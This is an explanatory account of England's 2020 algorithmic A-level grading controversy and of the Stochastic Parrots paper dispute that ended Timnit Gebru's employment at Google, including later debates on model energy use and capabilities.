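| Type of school or college | 2019 exams | 2020 formula | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| State comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside council control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
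| State selective | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form, further education and tertiary colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained only slightly more than comprehensives relative to where they started, about 11% compared with 10%. Colleges, which often teach large groups, gained almost nothing.

### How accurate it was

Ofqual compared eleven methods by using each to predict the 2019 grades from earlier years' results, then checking the predictions against the real grades. It had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. The test therefore assumed that every school would rank its students perfectly.

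Even on that assumption, the chosen formula gave the right grade to only 68% of students in history, 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. The tests left out the small-class rule, which would have replaced most of the Italian predictions with teachers' grades. One rejected method was more accurate in all four A-level subjects that Ofqual used for comparison, by up to 1.7 percentage points. Ofqual also wanted a method that was easy to run and explain, and that treated different groups of students evenly.

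Ofqual preferred a looser measure, which counted a grade from the formula as accurate if it was within one grade of the student's real one. By that measure, the formula was accurate for more than 90% of students at schools with at least ten entries in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual also pointed out that exams are imprecise, because two examiners can give the same script different grades, and that the formula's error rates were similar. But if an examiner makes a mistake, someone else can mark the script again, and students graded by the formula had no script to re-mark.

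### Results day

On 13 August students learned their grades. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades (about 281,000), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. The national results were still better than in 2019, with 27.6% of entries at A or A*.

Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teachers' proposal. But a drop of one grade was enough for a student to lose a university place if the offer required the higher grade. Losses could also add up across subjects. *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, an official study by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, found that 10.3% of candidates received results three or more grades lower in total than their teachers had proposed.

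Poorer students appeared to have lost most. Among students from the most deprived third of neighbourhoods, teachers had put 85.0% of grades at C or above, and the formula cut this to 74.6%. The share fell by 10.4 percentage points for these students and 8.3 for the least deprived third, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) reported Ofqual's reply that better-off students usually get higher grades, which leaves their teachers less room to be over-generous. At A and A*, however, better-off students' grades fell further, according to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020).

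Comparing the formula's results with those of 2019 avoids the problem of generous teachers and mostly supports Ofqual's defence. The share of grades at C or above rose from 72.6% to 74.6% for the most deprived third and from 80.3% to 81.0% for the least deprived, so the gap narrowed. The gap widened on one measure, the share at A or A*, which fell from 18.1% to 18.0% among students eligible for free school meals and rose from 24.2% to 25.1% among other students.

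Ofqual's analysis also lacked data on the social background of the students behind about 16% of entries. Noden and colleagues found that this information was missing for more than 40% of candidates at private schools, so the comparison left out many of the students whose results had risen most.

### Fairness to groups and to individuals

Ofqual assessed fairness between groups, and wanted a method that would neither widen nor narrow existing gaps, such as the one between richer and poorer students. This is a weaker aim than group fairness in the usual sense of equal rates. The formula suited this aim well because if every school gets roughly its past results again, the gaps between groups stay roughly the same.

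Students who objected had a different standard in mind, which researchers call individual fairness. It holds that people who are alike in the ways that matter should be treated alike. Under the algorithm, two equally good students could get different grades because earlier students at their schools had done better or worse. In a normal year, the student at the weaker school could beat expectations by doing well in the exam, but in 2020 there were no exams and the algorithm used the school's past results instead.

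Ofqual could answer that teachers' grades fail the same standard. Schools had no common guide to how generously to grade, so a student at a strict school would lose out to an equally good student at a lenient one. This is a strong argument for standardising grades in some way, but it does not show that the result was right for any particular student. Noden and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether the formula or the teachers came closer to the grade a given candidate would have earned.

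### Warnings, protests and reversal

Ofqual had plenty of warning about the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered it two independent experts in April, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a five-year confidentiality agreement and the society refused. In July the House of Commons education committee warned that the system could disadvantage some groups. It asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could examine it, but Ofqual published the full method only with the results.

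Scotland, which runs its own exams, released its results first, on 4 August. Its exam authority had lowered about 125,000 of the grades teachers had submitted. This cut the pass rate at Higher, the main university entrance qualification, by 15.2 percentage points for the most deprived students and 6.9 for the least deprived. A week later the Scottish government restored the teachers' grades. Williamson kept the English formula but promised that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for such appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same day.

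By then students were protesting in Westminster, some chanting "Fuck the algorithm". On 17 August Ofqual announced that every student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. GCSE results were due three days later, and GCSE students never received calculated grades.

Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm". This was misleading, because the formula did much of what his government had asked for. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that it had originally advised holding socially distanced exams, and that it had been a mistake to think the public would ever accept calculated grades. In 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the episode and found that officials had not fully communicated the model's limits and uncertainty.

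### What the teachers' grades changed

The reversal improved at least one grade for 68% of candidates. It also brought the grade inflation that Ofqual had feared, with 38.1% of A-level grades in England at A or A*, up from 25.2% the year before. That share rose to 44.3% in 2021, when schools again decided the grades and no formula adjusted them, and fell to 26.5% by 2023, after exams had returned.

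*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared the teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, but gaps between groups of students changed little. At A level, girls gained slightly on boys, and students in the most deprived areas, at private schools or in small classes gained slightly on others. Together, the student and school characteristics studied, other than earlier exam results, explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

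*Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), an FE News notice of Ofqual's research, reports that the formula would have preserved the earlier group patterns even more closely than the teachers' grades did. By Ofqual's own test of fairness, then, the government replaced the better method with a slightly worse one. But the teachers' grades were based on someone's judgement of the student's own work, an advantage the test could not measure.

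### How the law would treat it now

European data protection law, which still applied in Britain in 2020, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Ofqual maintained that its grading was not solely automated, because teachers had supplied the rankings and exam board staff were involved in the process. Campaigners had begun legal challenges, but the reversal came before any court ruled on the point.

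The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that right with looser rules, which took effect in early 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

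The grades in small classes would probably fall outside these rules, because teachers decided them. In larger classes teachers supplied the ranking, but nobody considered whether the resulting grade was right for the student, so a court could well call those decisions solely automated. The Act would not forbid such a formula, but the appeals process of 2020 would probably have to change. Stratton and colleagues describe a process for schools that suspected an error in the data or in the allocation of grades. A student who deserved a better grade than the school's record allowed had no grounds for appeal and could only sit an exam that autumn. Under the new rules, a person would have to be able to reconsider the grade itself, using mock exams and schoolwork in place of an exam script.

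## The Stochastic Parrots paper and Gebru's exit from Google

Timnit Gebru's job at Google ended on 2 December 2020, after a dispute over a paper about large language models. These systems are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Google announced in 2019 that it was using one such model, BERT, in its search engine. In June 2020 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, which could write fluent text in many styles, and Google's researchers were building more powerful models of their own.

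In September, 40 Google employees met to discuss the technology's future, but nobody invited the Ethical AI team that Gebru led with Margaret Mitchell, according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). That month Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they decided to write a paper together. Seven people worked on it, five of them at Google. Gebru later told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that the authors had expected the paper to be an interesting survey and nothing radical.

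### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier studies, without running new experiments, and asked whether language models could be too big. They first discussed energy use. Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated in 2019 that one neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate designs and keeps the best, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Bender and colleagues objected that the people harmed by such emissions are seldom the ones who benefit. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be underwater by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

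Their second argument was that even a huge collection of web text is a skewed sample of what people think. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, from pages that Reddit users linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Harassment drives some people off such sites. Developers then filter the text they collect. The makers of C4, a widely used collection, discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues warned that this would also remove pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves.

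Jesse Dodge and colleagues confirmed the warning later in 2021, when they found that the C4 filter had removed 42% of the documents that a classifier judged to be in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in white-aligned English.

Bender and colleagues also described a "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect more text than anyone can later describe. They recommended collecting only as much as a project could document. Almost no developer of a leading model has followed that advice, which would have ruled out most of the systems now in use. The risk became clear in December 2023, when researchers at Stanford found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned images that had been public since 2022. Its makers took it offline and released a cleaned version in 2024, but people had already trained image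 generators on the original.

The paper's title comes from its argument about meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this earlier in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps a cable between two islands. By listening to the islanders' messages, it learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually it can pass for one of them. But when an islander asks for help fighting off a bear, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. Bender and colleagues argued that language models likewise learn only the form of language. They described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, and called it a stochastic parrot. (Stochastic means governed by chance.)

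On this view, readers supply the meaning of machine-generated text themselves, which makes fluent errors dangerous. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and colleagues also expected people to use language models to write term papers and to fill extremist message boards with imaginary supporters.

Finally, Bender and colleagues argued for shifting some research effort to methods that need less data, which would also help speakers of languages with little text online. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and many researchers were trying to raise scores on tests of understanding that a model could pass without understanding anything. In 2019, for example, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a test in which a model picks the assumption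 that makes an argument work. BERT scored up to 77%, close to an untrained person's score. It had learned that words like "not" were more common in the right answers, and once Niven and Kao balanced those words, it did about as well as guessing.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked researchers to weigh a project's energy use and financial cost before starting it, to consult the people it might harm, and to hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It also suggested watermarking machine-written text so that people could detect it, and called for special care with systems built to imitate humans.

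### Google's internal review

Google's researchers needed internal approval before submitting a paper to a conference. The authors planned to submit theirs to FAccT, whose deadline was 7 October 2020. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote in an email to staff on 3 December that reviewers needed two weeks but the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline. He said that someone had then approved it, and the authors had submitted it, without waiting for the reviewers' comments, but he did not name who approved it. Platformer reproduced the email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

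Google employees replied with a letter that, according to Vice, used figures from the review system to show that most approvals came just before a deadline and 41% came after it. The letter also gave slightly different dates, with the paper entering review on 7 October and getting approval the next day. Either way, the review took far less than two weeks, which was normal if the figures are right. Nicolas Le Roux, the Google researcher who had criticised LeCun's tone in June, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

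Gebru had been open about the project. Simonite reported that she had told the communications department and Dean, who answered that he would learn from reading the paper.

On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president who worked under Dean, called Gebru to a video meeting at about two hours' notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalled her saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections that he could read to Gebru but not give her. According to Gebru's notes, the list contained no specific edits. The objections included claims that the paper was too casual and too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

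Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply in which she asked how the authors could revise the paper. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia had responded only by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

### A firing or a resignation

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave the company after taking time to make sure her team would be stable.

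The second email went to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them, and to think about outside pressure, such as from Congress. She described the order to withdraw the paper as an example of silencing marginalised people.

Gebru was on holiday in Texas the next evening when a member of her team messaged to ask whether she had resigned. Gebru found an email in her personal inbox from Kacholia, who rejected the conditions and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." Kacholia added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

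Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Dean's email stressed that she had threatened to leave unless Google revealed the name of everyone consulted about the paper. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru had offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her terms, and Google chose to end her employment at once, citing her conduct as a further reason, which is closer to a firing than a resignation. Vice reported that California law also considers a worker fired if the employer dismisses them immediately after they give notice, but no court ruled on the case.

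Dean also claimed that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* found that the draft had 128 references, including some on reducing models' size and cost. Bender said she was open to adding others. Authors usually fix missing references by revising the paper, which Gebru had asked to do. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after her exit, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*.

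Google's motives are still unclear. Some employees thought it was protecting search and advertising, and others blamed rivalry with teams closer to its products. Gebru had also clashed repeatedly with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees, and one Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Google said it kept the objections from her because managers feared she would spread them around the company.

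### The aftermath at Google

By 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter in support of Gebru, according to Fortune (2020). By 15 December the total was about 6,900, including more than 2,600 employees. The letter called her removal "unprecedented research censorship", as NPR (2020) reported.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 9 December. He said he was sorry that Gebru's departure had led some of them to question their place at the company, and he promised a review of what had happened, but he did not say that the decision had been wrong. A week later the Ethical AI team sent him its demands, which Eidelson and Bergen describe in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (2020). The team wanted to stop reporting to Kacholia, and it wanted Google to commit publicly to academic integrity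 and offer Gebru a more senior job, but she did not return.

Mitchell had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its security rules and taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google had dismissed her for raising concerns about race and gender. When the paper came out in March, it listed her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and included a note that some authors had removed their names because their employer required it. Bender named the three missing authors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, in a 2022 talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

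Google finished its review in February 2021 without publishing the findings. Dean apologised for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity" and announced that progress on diversity would count in senior executives' performance reviews. Google also put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and promised researchers firmer guidance. A Google source told Simonite that, in practice, papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams, the kind of reviewers whose anonymous objections had started the dispute.

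Other Google papers were affected too. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced a separate check that year for papers on "sensitive topics", and that managers had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had toned down another paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology.

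Bengio, whom both women considered an ally, resigned in April, as Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*. He then went to Apple. FAccT dropped Google as a sponsor. On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after leaving Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. She wanted a place where researchers could study AI without depending on money from technology companies or the military.

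### The carbon estimate

Dean's complaint about the energy section had some substance. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Google had run the architecture search behind the 284-tonne estimate, and from its records they put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed the search trained full-size models, when it had used small proxy models. That error alone made the estimate almost 19 times too high. The rest of the gap came from Google's chips and data centre, which were more efficient than the averages Strubell's team had used.

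But Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure. Training Google's Switch Transformer had emitted only 59 tonnes, although it had almost nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model saves energy by using only a small part of its network for each piece of text. Bender and colleagues had therefore relied on a bad number and treated size as a better guide to emissions than it is, but they were right that training a leading model could emit hundreds of tonnes. Google was better placed than anyone to correct the number before publication.

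Since then models have become more efficient, but their total energy use has grown. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, a thirty-third as much as a year earlier. Yet Google's emissions rose by about half between 2019 and 2024. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 had emitted about 73,000 tonnes, more than 130 times as much as training GPT-3. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expected the amount to more than double by 2030.

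The debate over who is harmed by AI's environmental effects now also covers local pollution. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue xAI over gas turbines powering its data centre in Memphis, near mostly Black neighbourhoods where the air was already polluted.

### Parrots and proofs

The paper's description of language models as parrots has aged worse than the rest of it. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that rejects any proof with an invalid step. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts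 described the disproof that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

No model could have copied that disproof from its training data, because the problem was open. A system that put phrases together haphazardly would also have almost no chance of producing a proof that Lean accepts. A defender of the paper could reply that Lean only applies rules to symbols, so formal mathematics is where skill with form should be enough. That is a fair point about meaning, but it removes much of the argument's practical force, because if a system can settle open research problems without understanding, we can predict little about its future abilities from its lack of understanding.

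Bender and colleagues described language models that learned only by predicting text. Developers now train models further by rewarding correct answers and working code, so the models learn from whether their output succeeds as well as from how people write.

Training on prediction alone can produce an internal model of the world, contrary to Bender and colleagues' claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any such model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered one. Othello is a very simple world, but the model had clearly formed a representation of it.

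The paper's warning that readers would trust fluent text has held up better. Lawyers in hundreds of court cases have filed documents citing rulings that a chatbot invented, because the citations looked real. Such errors happen when people trust fluent text without checking it, whether or not models understand anything.

Bender has not changed her mind. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and Alex Hanna, a former member of Gebru's team, call language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that any understanding is in the reader's head. Mitchell now makes a different argument. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), she and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as they give a system more control. That concern becomes more serious as models become more capable.

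### Relations with AI safety researchers

Gebru had never shared the fear that AI might escape human control. In 2016 she wrote that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community" and not about machines taking over. Still, relations were cordial enough in 2020 that people who worked on such long-term risks helped with the paper, which thanks Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, then or recently at OpenAI, for their comments. The split became more public in November 2022, when Gebru argued in a *Wired* essay that effective altruism, a movement that had funded much of the work on catastrophic risk, was promoting a dangerous idea of AI safety and helping to drive the race to build powerful AI. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute cited the parrots paper in its call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and her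 three listed co-authors supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but objected that it dwelt on imagined future minds and ignored the workers and communities that companies were already harming. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own.
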